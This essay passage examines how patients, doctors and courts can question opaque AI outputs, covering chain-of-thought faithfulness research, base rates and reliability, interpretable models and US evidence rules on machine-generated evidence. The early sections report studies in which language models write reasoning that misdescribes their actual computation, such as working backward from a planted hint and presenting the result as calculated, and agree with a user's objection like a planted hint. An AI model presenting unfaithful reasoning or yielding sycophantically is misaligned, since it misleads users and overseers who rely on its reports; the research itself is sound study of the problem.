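Researchers can sometimes examine a model's computation directly. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers identified patterns of activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku that correspond to recognizable concepts, and traced how these patterns influenced one another. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95.

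When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model said it had added the ones, carried the 1, then added the tens, as children learn to do in school. That method is correct, but the researchers had found a different one inside the model. Anthropic suggests that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people have written, but has to develop its own way of doing the arithmetic. If so, a model can misdescribe its calculation without having been trained to conceal it. A model might likewise support a medical recommendation with good reasons learned from textbooks, even though it reached the recommendation in another way.

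The study also compared chains of thought. For a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that it was taking the square root of 64, and the researchers found that step in its internal computation. Another problem asked for five times the cosine of a very large number, which the model could not easily calculate, and included a suggested answer of 4. The model worked backwards from 4 to get a cosine of 0.8, then wrote 0.8 as if it had calculated it. Both chains of thought looked like ordinary working, but only the first was faithful.

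Anthropic estimated that it took a few hours of human effort to understand the results of this kind of inspection, even for a prompt of only tens of words, and that the method captured only a fraction of the total computation. Some of what it showed could also have been an artifact of the tools. A doctor could not have used it to check a long answer about a patient's chart.

### Four conditions for a faithful chain of thought

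Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough, without further checks, to explain a model's answer. They set four conditions for it to count as a faithful explanation:

- **Causal relevance:** each step makes a difference. If someone can replace a step with its opposite and still get the same answer, the step is irrelevant.
- **Causal dependence:** the answer depends on the stated reasoning and not on some other motive or cue.
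- **Completeness:** the text includes every important cause of the answer, though not every internal calculation.
- **Soundness:** the steps meet the proper standards of reasoning, such as logic or the law.

Soundness does not fit well with the other three conditions. Barez and colleagues call all four jointly necessary, but concede that soundness is not strictly required because a model may reason badly. A questioner needs an accurate report of bad reasoning because it shows where the recommendation went wrong.

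The other three conditions are harder to meet than they look, because a language model carries out many computations in parallel but writes a single argument. For example, it can find the square root of 144 by recalling that 12 × 12 = 144, by calculating or by matching a familiar pattern. If a researcher deletes the line "144 = 12 × 12", the model may still answer 12 by another route, so even a correct line can fail the test of causal relevance.

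A careful reader can spot some failures. A model may write that the third side of a triangle is 16 cm, then add 13 cm to the other two sides without comment and get the right perimeter. The written steps don't lead to the answer, so something outside them must have produced it.

Barez and colleagues also examined how other researchers use chains of thought. They had GPT-4o, a language model, classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025, and checked the results in high-stakes fields by hand. In 21.7% of the papers, the method or safety argument relied on the chain of thought as an account of what the model had computed. The share was 40% among medical papers, though that was only 14 of 35.

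One objection is that people rationalize too. Barez and colleagues reply that people in critical jobs can face cross-examination against documents and other direct evidence, while researchers often accept a chain of thought without any such check. Their reply is more about how people use language models than about the models themselves. A doctor can compare a model's reasons with the patient's chart, and a hospital that doesn't ask anyone to do this is at fault.

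### When a task needs written steps

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, treats a language model's chain of thought as a scratchpad. The scratchpad should be most informative when the model can't do the task without one. Similarly, people can add 36 and 59 in their heads, but most need paper to multiply two long numbers, and the paper then records much of what they did.

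METR chose mathematics problems that a model had failed ten times out of ten and added a clue to the answer. Some clues stated the answer outright, while others had to be worked out, such as an email indicating that the answer was the solution to a brainteaser plus 4. The researchers measured how well each model could work out the clue without writing anything first. In 21,272 runs, the clue was too hard for the model to work out that way, and the researchers found only three of these runs in which the model plausibly neither showed the main steps of its reasoning nor mentioned the clue.

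This is strong evidence that reasoning text can be informative, but METR used a looser standard than the hint tests did. A model passed if it wrote out the steps for solving the clue, even if it never acknowledged using it. When METR required an explicit mention, the models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues consistently.

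Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar difference by reading the internal activity of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On easy questions that mainly required recall, they could identify the final answer long before the reasoning text revealed it, while the models went on writing as if the question were still open. On difficult science questions with several steps, the reasoning appeared genuine. The text also changed direction almost entirely in responses where the internal activity showed a large shift, so a line such as "wait, that can't be right" can reflect a real change inside the model.

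Even when some steps matter, readers may be unable to tell which. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step in mathematical reasoning by having the model finish the problem 50 times from that point. A step's importance is

A = Q − V

where V is the chance of reaching the original final answer before the model writes the step, and Q is the chance afterwards.

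In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake. The two steps look equally important on the page, but only the second changed the model's chance of reaching the correct answer. The first was about the setup of the problem. The second was about the coordinates of one point, where the model found a wrong sign, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues then asked language models to pick out the important steps from the text. The more capable models beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score the measurements allowed. Special training helped considerably with responses that ended in a wrong answer, but much less with correct ones. Easier sets of problems produced fewer responses with any important step. The experiments used fairly small models and mostly mathematics problems, so the figures may not apply to medical advice.

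Which tasks are hard depends on the model. In the tests by Du and colleagues, larger models did better mainly because, in more cases, they were already likely to reach the right answer before writing any steps. METR's reassuring result may therefore apply to fewer tasks as models improve. It is also unclear whether a recommendation to move a patient needs written steps at all, since a capable model might reach one immediately from the chart and write reasons to fit it.

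### What a good answer to "why?" supports

The model's paragraph about lactate and blood pressure can still be useful to the patient, because the doctor can check its claims. If the chart confirms both readings and the doctor agrees that together they justify closer monitoring, the patient has a good argument for the move, regardless of how the model reached its recommendation.

The more often wrong advice comes with an equally good explanation, the less a good explanation supports the model's reliability. Suppose 80 of 100 recommendations are right, and a layperson finds the reasons convincing in 90% of cases, whether the advice is right or wrong. Then 72 of the 90 convincing recommendations are right, which is still 80%, so the explanations do not help the layperson tell right advice from wrong. In the experiment with the fictional system Theta, people rated the explanations for right and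 wrong answers almost identically.

A doctor who checks the reasons can do better. Suppose 80 of 100 recommendations are right, and the reasons pass the check for 90% of the right ones but only 45% of the wrong ones. Then 81 recommendations pass, and 72 of those, or 89%, are right. The improvement comes from the doctor's knowledge and the patient's chart. If a recommendation rests on a pattern that no doctor recognizes, this check can't confirm it, and a familiar reason in the explanation may hide the pattern.

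A good answer also doesn't commit the model to the reason it gives. That reason may influence what the model writes later in the same conversation, but it doesn't carry over to a new conversation about another patient. Doctors differ in this respect because their colleagues can hold them to the reasons they give.

Another problem with cross-examining a language model is that the questions can change its answers. When a human expert gives way under questioning, the questioner has often found a real weakness, but a language model may change its answer because the patient's objection works like a planted hint. If the patient writes, "I feel fine, so surely I can stay here," and the model then agrees, the patient hasn't learned whether the objection was any good. To check for this, the doctor could open two new conversations with the same chart, noting in one that the patient wants to stay and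 in the other that the patient wants to move. If the model recommends whatever the patient wants each time, its agreement is no reason to stay or to move.

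## Testing a claim without an explanation of the model

The patient can learn a lot about whether to believe a score without knowing how the model computed it. The hospital can report how often the model has been right, or replace it with a model that people can read. People can check some claims directly, whatever produced them. For the rest, a doctor can look for evidence that doesn't come from the model, and the patient can ask how to dispute the result.

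### Reliability as a reason for belief

Computational reliabilism is the view that people can justifiably believe the output of an opaque program if the program is reliable. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, developed it for computer simulations. They start from Humphreys's definition of opacity and consider what would follow if people had to check every step of a computation before believing the result. Nobody has the time or memory to do this for a large simulation, so nobody could justifiably believe any of its results. Durán and Formanek reject the requirement and name four kinds of evidence that can take its place. On the ward, these might be:

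- verification and validation, in which engineers check that the program does the intended calculation and compare its forecasts with what happened to patients
- robustness analysis, in which they test whether the forecasts stay accurate when conditions vary, for example in other hospitals
- a history of successful and unsuccessful use
- expert knowledge, such as specialists' judgment of whether the model's design and results fit what medicine already knows

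Durán and Jongsma (2021) applied this view to medicine in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms*. They answered the argument from opacity by saying that the evidence for a score comes from outside the model's steps.

The philosopher Krishnan reached a similar position in 2020 by asking what interpretability is for. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, draw on Krishnan's work to describe interpretability as a means to other ends, such as justifying a model's outputs, detecting its biases and reconciling its outputs with human judgment. If so, other methods may serve those ends as well. Researchers in 2019 found the racial bias in the system that used spending as a measure of medical need, even though, as *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* points out, that system was not explainable. The article would allow unexplainable medical tools, at least lower-risk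 ones, if they pass rigorous performance tests and an administrative body reviews them.

Critics of computational reliabilism mostly complain that it is too unspecific. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, notes that it doesn't specify how accurate or robust a medical model has to be, so a model only slightly better than a poor predecessor could count as reliable. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, add that the last two kinds of evidence assume a field with settled standards for using such models, which medicine and criminal justice do not yet have. A doctor who tells a patient that the model is reliable therefore says very little about what the patient needs to know, which is how often it is right, for which patients and under what conditions.

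### How a good test can give mostly false alarms

Suppose a company advertises an alarm with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Here sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients for whom the alarm goes off, and specificity is the share of stable patients for whom it stays silent. A hospital uses it on a ward where 2% of patients deteriorate. For every 1,000 patients, the expected results are:

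| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deteriorate | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Stay stable | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 alarms are true, or about 16%. In general, if the base rate is the share of all patients who deteriorate,

share of true alarms = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

On a ward where 20% of patients deteriorate, the same program's alarms would be correct 69% of the time. A company that tested it on very sick patients could honestly advertise that figure, but it would mislead a patient on the quieter ward. The overall accuracy of 90% is no more helpful, since a program that never raised an alarm would be 98% accurate on the quieter ward.

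A 16% chance of deterioration may still justify moving a patient. If a missed case is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary move, the threshold for moving a patient is 5%, so 16% is high enough. If a missed case is only four times as bad, the threshold rises to 20% and 16% is too low. The absence of an alarm is more informative, because only 2 of the 884 patients without one deteriorate.

An alarm also groups together all patients above the threshold, including those who barely exceed it. A patient with a score of 0.9 should ask what happened to past patients with scores close to 0.9. If about nine in ten of them deteriorated, the scores are well calibrated in that range. If only four in ten did, the doctor should treat a score of 0.9 as a 40% risk.

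### The test records and the patient's own group

Grote and colleagues explain what a test on held-back records guarantees. If the N test records are random draws from the same population as the model's future patients, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(measured accuracy is off by ε or more) ≤ 2 × exp(−2Nε²)

With 1,000 test records, the chance that the test result is off by five percentage points or more is at most 1.4%. This bound holds only if the developers did not use the test records to choose the model. If they look at the results, adjust the model and test it again on the same records, the new result will tend to overstate the model's performance. Performance on the training records is a much poorer guide to performance on new cases, because a large network can fit even random noise almost perfectly and then fail on records it has not seen.

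A model can perform well on average but poorly for one group. Suppose 1,000 of the patients in a large test deteriorated, and the alarm caught 900 of them. Of the 1,000, 100 had kidney disease, and the alarm caught 45 of those and 855 of the other 900. Its sensitivity was 90% overall, but it was 95% for patients without kidney disease and 45% for patients with it, so the absence of an alarm should give patients with kidney disease little reassurance.

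Figures for smaller groups are less certain. With 100 deteriorating patients, a measured sensitivity of 45% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, and with 20 it is about 22 points. A patient also belongs to many groups. Three different figures could apply to an 80-year-old with kidney disease who has just had surgery, but the hospital may have only a handful of records from patients who fit all three descriptions.

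In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) uses this problem to argue against computational reliabilism. When a doctor and a model disagree, that view seems to recommend following whichever is more reliable. But the doctor might do better among local patients and the model among all patients with the disease, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one comparison. A sensible compromise is to compare the model's accuracy with the doctor's in the narrowest relevant group that has enough cases to give a useful figure. Many hospitals probably don't record how accurate their doctors' forecasts are.

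### When conditions change

Results on held-back records no longer guarantee a model's accuracy when its new patients differ from the test population. Grote describes a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed expert ophthalmologists during development. But at a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many images that the model could not grade. Other models detected Covid-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy, but many relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. These clues can disappear when another hospital prepares its images differently.

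Hatherley gives examples of changes that hospital staff might not connect with the model. New record-keeping software can store the same measurements in a different format. Wealthier people may move into the neighborhood and bring different patterns of disease. A celebrity's diagnosis may prompt many more people to seek testing for a rare condition. If most of those people are healthy, the base rate falls and a larger share of alarms will be false, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

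The philosopher Alex John London proposed in 2019 that medicine should evaluate models as it evaluates drugs, preferably in randomized trials. Grote agrees that a model should be judged by its effect on patients' health, which more accurate diagnoses do not always improve. But he doubts that a model's trial results apply to other hospitals as well as a drug's do, because a model may perform worse even at another hospital in the same city.

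A local trial could still fill a gap in the model's record. When staff act on every alarm, nobody learns which patients would have stayed well without the move. The hospital could run the model on several wards but show its alarms on only some of them, chosen at random. It could then follow the flagged patients on the other wards under ordinary care, and compare patients' health between the two groups of wards to see whether showing the alarms helped.

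### When the model changes

Developers often retrain a model on newer data when conditions change, and the old test results then describe a version that the hospital no longer uses. Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for cases where experts cannot say why the current version gives a different output from an earlier version for the same case. Two patients with identical symptoms and histories could receive different diagnoses if one is seen before an update and the other after it, or if they go to different hospitals that bought the same system but updated it with their own records.

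The newer answer isn't always the better one. Adding training data can sometimes reduce a model's accuracy, overall or for the group it serves worst. Even an unchanged average can conceal a large reshuffling of errors. Hatherley discusses a measure called the compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

Suppose the old and new versions are each right about 900 of the same 1,000 patients, but both are right about only 820. The compatibility score is 820 ÷ 900, or 91%. Accuracy is still 90%, but the new version is wrong about 80 patients whom the old version judged correctly. Doctors who had learned when to distrust the old version may trust the new one in the wrong cases. Hatherley cites experiments in which the joint performance of people and a model dropped sharply after an update and recovered only as users learned how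 the new version behaved.

Explanation methods such as SHAP don't solve this, because they describe one version at a time. Hatherley suggests developers could publish an "update card" with each new version, listing changes in its accuracy, training data and known limits. The doctor would at least learn from the card that the old figures no longer apply, but not why one patient's score changed. If the model updates every other day, nobody could keep the cards current. For a high-stakes use, the hospital could keep a version fixed until someone has tested its replacement on local patients.

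### Using a model that people can read

Rudin proposes using an interpretable model in the first place instead of explaining an opaque one. The usual objection is that an interpretable model would predict less accurately. If so, a hospital that insisted on readable rules would miss some patients whom an opaque model would have identified.

Grote and Buchholz know of no proof that accuracy and interpretability must trade off. Much depends on the type of data. On tables of meaningful measurements, simple models often perform about as well as complex ones. Grote and Buchholz cite Rudin's example of a three-rule model, based on age and past crimes, that predicted rearrest as accurately as the commercial program COMPAS. Simple models are much less competitive on images. They are also far less accurate than AlphaFold2 at predicting protein structures, a task for which Grote and Buchholz think accuracy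 clearly matters more than interpretability for now.

Simple models do well on tables of measurements like vital signs and laboratory results, but a simple formula might still not match the hospital's present model. To find out, someone has to build the best simple model they can and test both on the same local patients. If the opaque model catches 90 of 100 deteriorating patients and the simple one catches 89 with the same number of false alarms, the hospital loses little by switching. If the simple one catches only 70, patients have good reason to prefer the opaque model.

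A patient could see from the toy model's formula, risk = 0.1 + 0.6 × A × B + 0.2 × C, that a portable X-ray adds 0.2 to the risk and that high lactate matters only alongside low blood pressure. Nobody would have to wonder whether a separate explanation accurately described the model. But a readable rule can still be wrong about patients, so it needs the same reliability tests as any other model.

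People may also fail to make good use of a model they can read. Grote and Buchholz describe experiments in which participants followed a simple model's predictions more easily than a complex model's but did not make better decisions or correct its mistakes. In another study, people with interpretable models became overconfident even when the output was obviously wrong. Grote and Buchholz advise caution about these results because the participants were mostly not experts, had little reason to try hard and had never used the models before. A doctor who works with the same formula every day might do better.

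For images, some researchers combine a neural network with parts that people can inspect. Grote and Buchholz describe a network that classifies masses in mammograms by comparing areas of a new image with typical examples it has learned. It shows which areas it used and how similar they were to the examples, and its accuracy is close to that of the best opaque models. A radiologist can dispute a comparison between two masses, although a neural network still calculates the similarity.

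### Interpretable language models

Until recently, it was unclear whether anyone could build a large language model this way. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights that the company Guide Labs trained to be interpretable from the start. They built a library of more than 33,000 concepts, used it to label over a trillion tokens of text, and then added a layer near the end of the model that represents the text in terms of such concepts. The score for each possible next word is an exact sum of contributions from this layer. The model can also trace an output to words in the prompt and to similar training data.

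Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept layer, varying the computing power by a factor of up to about a thousand. The layer slightly reduced performance, but the reduction did not grow with scale, and the larger models matched the human concepts more closely. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

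If this worked on a patient's chart, a doctor who had typed "I suspect sepsis" could see how much that remark contributed to the model's recommendation. A chain of thought often omits such influences. However, some of each output passes through a part of the layer that has no human labels. Most of the network also comes before the layer, so the sum doesn't show how the model decided that a concept applied. Steerling-8B shows that a language model of its size can be interpretable without losing much performance. But it is small compared with the leading language models of 2026, so it doesn't show that a hospital could buy an equally interpretable version of the strongest models.

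### Outputs that people can check

For some claims, neither the model's workings nor its record matters. Duede explains this with a distinction from the philosophy of science between discovering a claim and justifying it. Besides the knots, he describes a neural network that predicted where aftershocks follow large earthquakes. The network scored 0.85 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, while the best existing theory scored 0.583. Researchers compared the network's output with known physical quantities and found three that accounted for nearly all the variation in its predictions. They could then use these quantities to improve the theory, which they justified by its fit with basic physics and its own predictions, without relying on the network.

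Mathematics provides the clearest examples. The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026) that OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of computer science, on October 26, 2026. The hypothesis held that, in the worst case, the time any algorithm needs to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions with up to three variables each. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a proof checked in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation the same month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

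Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules, so readers don't have to know how OpenAI's model found the argument or how often it is wrong about other problems. They still have to confirm that the formal statement in Lean means the same as the hypothesis, because a valid proof of a slightly different statement would not refute it. They also rely on the checking program, but people wrote its rules and can inspect them.

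One patient's outcome can't show that a risk score was right, because a patient with a 90% risk may stay well and one with a 5% risk may deteriorate. Repeating the arithmetic would show only that the computer ran the model correctly. Evidence for the score therefore has to come from groups of similar patients.

The doctor can avoid some of this difficulty by using the alarm only to decide whom to examine. If the examination reveals a serious infection, the infection justifies the move, and the patient can question that diagnosis as usual. But if the examination finds nothing unusual, the model may have detected a real pattern that doctors cannot see, or it may be wrong, and the doctor has to go back to the model's record.

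### Combining the alarm with independent evidence

How much an examination adds depends on how often it would give the same result if the alarm were false. Suppose that on the ward with 116 alarms, 18 of them true, a doctor who hasn't seen the alarms examines all 116 patients. The doctor finds worrying signs in about 14 of the 18 patients who will deteriorate (80%) and about 20 of the 98 who will not (20%).

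| Result of the examination | Will deteriorate | Will stay stable | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worrying signs | 14.4 | 19.6 | 42% |
| No worrying signs | 3.6 | 78.4 | 4% |

The alarm alone justified a move only under the 5% threshold. After the examination, under either policy, a patient should move if there are worrying signs and can stay otherwise.

The calculation assumes that the doctor's errors are unrelated to the model's. This assumption fails if both rely on the same mistaken laboratory result, or if the doctor sees the alarm first and interprets ambiguous signs as worrying. As with Goldman's second expert, the doctor's agreement adds little evidence unless the doctor has an independent way of judging. The hospital could repeat the blood test and ask a colleague who hasn't seen the score to examine the patient, though there may not be time for this in an urgent case.

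### A procedure for disagreeing

Evidence against a prediction is of little use if nobody can act on it. *Shaping Our Tools* (2020), a chapter about decision tools for professionals such as doctors and lawyers, argues that developers should make systems contestable, meaning that people can challenge their predictions. It calls explanations too passive for this, because users receive them but have to go elsewhere to object. In a contestable system, users can question and correct the output as part of ordinary use.

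The chapter takes three design principles from Hirsch and colleagues, who worked on a machine-learning system for assessing and training psychotherapists. Developers should introduce a system in stages and let expert users correct it. Users should be able to trace an overall score back to the parts that produced it. They should be able to ask questions and record disagreements, so that harmful patterns can be noticed. The chapter adds that professionals should set thresholds where they use the system, and that the thresholds should stay visible.

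On the ward, a doctor might open the score, find the lactate reading behind it, mark the reading as doubtful and enter a new one. If the doctor still disagreed, they could overrule the alarm, and the system would record the reason. Someone would later check what happened to the patients whom doctors had kept on the ward despite an alarm. If most stayed well, the hospital could raise the threshold or send the model back to its developers. If many deteriorated, the doctors would learn that they had been overruling alarms too readily.

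*Shaping Our Tools* calls contestable design a research agenda, not a set of settled techniques. A hospital could easily let doctors record objections that nobody reads. Busy or junior doctors may rarely object, and Grote notes that junior clinicians tend to defer to a model's output. If the developers retrain the model on doctors' corrections, its later agreement with those doctors will be weaker evidence that it is correct, because it will partly have learned to imitate them.

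The procedure also helps the doctor more directly than the patient, who never sees the system. Grote thinks that interpreting explanations of a model is too much to ask of patients, and that doctors should tell them what they need to know about how the model works. This depends on patients knowing what to ask, whether or not they also have a legal right to contest the result.

### Questions for the doctor

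This list starts with questions a doctor can answer at the bedside, followed by those the hospital or the company may have to look up. In an emergency, the first three matter most.

1. **What does the score predict, and over how many hours?** Without a definite outcome and period, nobody can say whether past forecasts were right.
2. **Are the readings behind it correct and recent?** If one looks doubtful, ask the doctor to repeat the measurement and rerun the score.
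3. **What would you advise if you had not seen the score?** An examination by someone who hasn't seen it is better still.
4. **Of the patients here with a score like mine, how many deteriorated?** An answer that gives only overall accuracy, or sensitivity and specificity, leaves out the base rate.
5. **How well does it work for patients like me?** Ask how many such patients were in the test, since a figure based on 20 people is very uncertain.
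6. **Who tested it, and on which patients?** The best answer is an independent test at this hospital, on records that played no part in building the model.
7. **Has the model or the hospital's routine changed since that test?** If so, ask whether anyone has tested it again.
8. **Has anyone compared it with a simple model that you could read?** If the simple one did equally well, ask why the hospital doesn't use it.
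9. **Who set the alarm threshold, and how did they weigh a missed case against an unnecessary move?** The patient may weigh them differently.
10. **If we decide against the score, who can overrule it, and who will check later whether we were right?** A good answer names a person and says where the doctor will record the reason.

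## Questioning model-based claims in court and under credit and data law

A patient who gets poor answers to these questions can refuse the move or ask another doctor. Each side in a US lawsuit can ask the judge to keep an unreliable expert claim from the jury, demand the records behind the claim and question the expert under oath. People refused credit have narrower rights, but they can demand reasons in both the United States and the European Union.

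### Rule 702 and output without an expert

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 sets the conditions for expert testimony in US federal courts. The side that offers an expert must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets four requirements:

1. It will help the judge or jury decide the case.
2. It is based on sufficient facts or data.
3. It is the product of reliable principles and methods.
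4. It reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the facts of the case.

An expert who relies on an opaque model can use test results to meet the third requirement. The fourth is harder to meet because the expert can show that the inputs were correct and that the case resembles those in the tests, but not how the model got from one person's data to its output.

Rule 702 clearly applies when a testifying expert uses AI to reach a conclusion, but it may not apply when no expert testifies. In a May 2026 report, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to these rules, gave the example of a witness who ran a facial recognition program without knowing how it works. The program might be unreliable for reasons that are hard to detect. The committee doubted that the rule against hearsay would help. Hearsay is a statement made outside court and offered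 as true, and the usual remedy is to question the speaker in court, but "an AI process cannot be cross-examined".

Nobody can put a program under oath or ask it what it noticed. But someone with access to the program can test the kind of hypothetical that lawyers put to experts, such as "Would you still think so if the blood pressure had been normal?", by changing the entry and running the program again. How far an opponent can question a model therefore depends partly on whether the opponent can use it.

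Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, would extend the hearsay rule to AI. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reports that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. If a person had told the officer this, the testimony would generally be hearsay. Under his proposal, some AI statements would still qualify for an exception, but several hearsay exceptions rest on reasons to think the speaker was sincere. Patients, for example, usually describe their symptoms truthfully because they want the right treatment. That reasoning doesn't apply to a model, so judges would probably end up asking for much the same test results as under Rule 702.

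### Proposed Rule 707

The committee's own proposal was a new Rule 707, which it published for comment in August 2025. It would have applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert, if the same conclusion from a witness would count as expert testimony. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* mentions one of the committee's examples, an AI diagnostic report offered in a malpractice case to show that a physician missed a diagnosis. The rule exempted simple instruments such as thermometers and scales.

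The committee received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, and the American Association for Justice warned that the rule could cover location data and surveillance footage, which courts routinely admit. Testimony that U.S. Courts published for a January 2026 hearing recommended writing separate standards for machines instead of reusing language meant for human experts. The committee's reporter, the law professor who prepares its drafts, replied that an expert's testimony about an AI conclusion would then have to meet two different standards.

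People also disagreed about whether the problem exists yet. The Justice Department said the problem had not appeared in court and that it would rather have no Rule 707. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, said defenders were already seeing such evidence. She distinguished a plain copy of a phone's contents, which may need no expert, from the output of an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns and infers relationships, which is work an expert would normally do.

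On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to advance the rule and instead revised it for further study. Members preferred a redraft that would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Members could also have chosen one of two stricter versions. One always required an expert to establish reliability, and the other also required an expert at trial so that the opponent could cross-examine them.

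A draft note to the revised rule lists what judges would usually consider. Suppose our patient had stayed on the ward, deteriorated and sued, and the hospital offered a low score from its model as evidence that nobody could have foreseen this. The judge might ask:

| What the judge would consider | A question about the hospital's score |
|---|---|
| Whether the inputs and training data suit the case | Did the training records include enough patients like this one? |
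| Validation in similar circumstances | Did anyone test the model on a ward where deterioration is about as common? |
| Records | Can someone reproduce the score from that night's readings, using the same version? |
| Independent evaluation and access | Has anyone outside the company tested it, and can the patient's own expert run it? |
| Information about how and why it works | Has the patient received what a human expert would have had to disclose? |

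Under the note, a judge should usually find that a system nobody can explain has not been shown to be reliable. But the party offering the output can still establish reliability by having an expert describe the system's training and show, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. This is close to the weaker rule that survived the argument from opacity, under which testing can replace case-specific reasons.

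The note is less clear about how often this should happen. It attributes the problem to machines that have "developed the ability to program itself", but a network can be just as opaque if its developers trained it once and never changed it. A judge who followed the first part of the note strictly would exclude most output from large networks, while one who readily accepted validation studies would admit much of it.

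A low error rate can also mislead a court. Suppose a face-matching program wrongly matches only one in 10,000 pairs of photographs of different people. If the police compare a suspect's image with photographs of a million people, they should expect about 100 wrong matches. Even if the program also finds the culprit, only about 1% of the matches are correct. The judge needs the error rate for the way the police used the program, which a test on single pairs of photographs does not measure.

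If the judge admits the output, the jury may still hear it without an expert the other side can question. The committee therefore suggests warning jurors not to assume evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. A general warning may have little effect, since the clinicians in the experiment with biased models mostly failed to correct for a fault even when an explanation showed it.

On October 15, 2026, the committee heard panels of experts in Boston on Rule 707 and on a separate proposal about fabricated recordings. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), the panelists struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. The redraft uses a 2020 statute's definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. That could include a three-input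 formula on a hospital computer, which a lawyer can check by hand, as well as a large neural network.

The rule's future now looks doubtful. *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported on November 3 that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. For now, parties have to rely on the existing rules. The Justice Department thinks judges can already demand an expert under Rule 611, which lets them control how parties present evidence.

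### Experts who use chatbots

When an expert does testify, the other side can ask what part AI played in the opinion. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes a Texas lawsuit over a 2020 factory explosion in Houston that killed three people. A few weeks before the trial, 3M hired an engineer named Autenrieth to assess whether its technicians had carried out safety checks properly. One of his prompts to ChatGPT was "Show how 3M is 0% at fault for the explosion at Watson Grinding." The plaintiffs' lawyers claimed that ChatGPT had created more than 80% of his report.

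They discovered this from a document listing the sources for his draft. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) reports that about 350 pages of his chat history came out without a court order during his deposition, the sworn questioning before trial. The plaintiffs' lawyers then called him as a witness at trial. The jury returned a verdict of $61.5 million and assigned 30% of the fault to 3M, though the verdict doesn't show how much the prompts influenced it.

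3M told CBS News that Autenrieth had reviewed the facts and reached his own conclusions before using AI to help prepare the report. His lawyer said that he had not delegated forming his opinions to ChatGPT. If that is true, and if he could defend each step of the engineering analysis, who drafted the sentences would matter little. But a well-argued report is poor evidence that he did the analysis, because ChatGPT could have supplied the arguments.

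The prompt also makes ChatGPT's apparent agreement nearly worthless by Goldman's test. A chatbot told to show that 3M was blameless will probably argue that it was, whether or not that is true. A lawyer could demonstrate this by giving the chatbot the same documents and asking it to show that 3M was entirely at fault. If it argued that side just as well, the jury would have to judge the arguments on their merits.

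In a Connecticut case, the Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, sued Shell and related companies, with the Harvard historian Naomi Oreskes as its expert. According to Mondaq's *Magistrate Judge Orders Production Of AI Prompts Used By Expert Witness*, her team used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to pick out the relevant documents from those Shell had handed over. Shell asked for the prompts the team had used.

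Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish granted the request in May 2026. In the order, quoted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Prompts Used by Expert Are Subject to Compelled Discovery* (2026), he treated the filtering as part of the expert's methodology and therefore "fair ground for discovery", the process in which each side obtains evidence from the other before trial. The foundation argued that the prompts were notes, which the parties had agreed not to request, but Farrish found the agreement too unclear to cover them. The foundation also said that Oreskes had used only search terms, all of which it had disclosed. Farrish doubted this because her assistant had mentioned prompts in a declaration. He ordered the foundation to disclose any prompts or queries, or to state after a diligent search that it had nothing more to produce.

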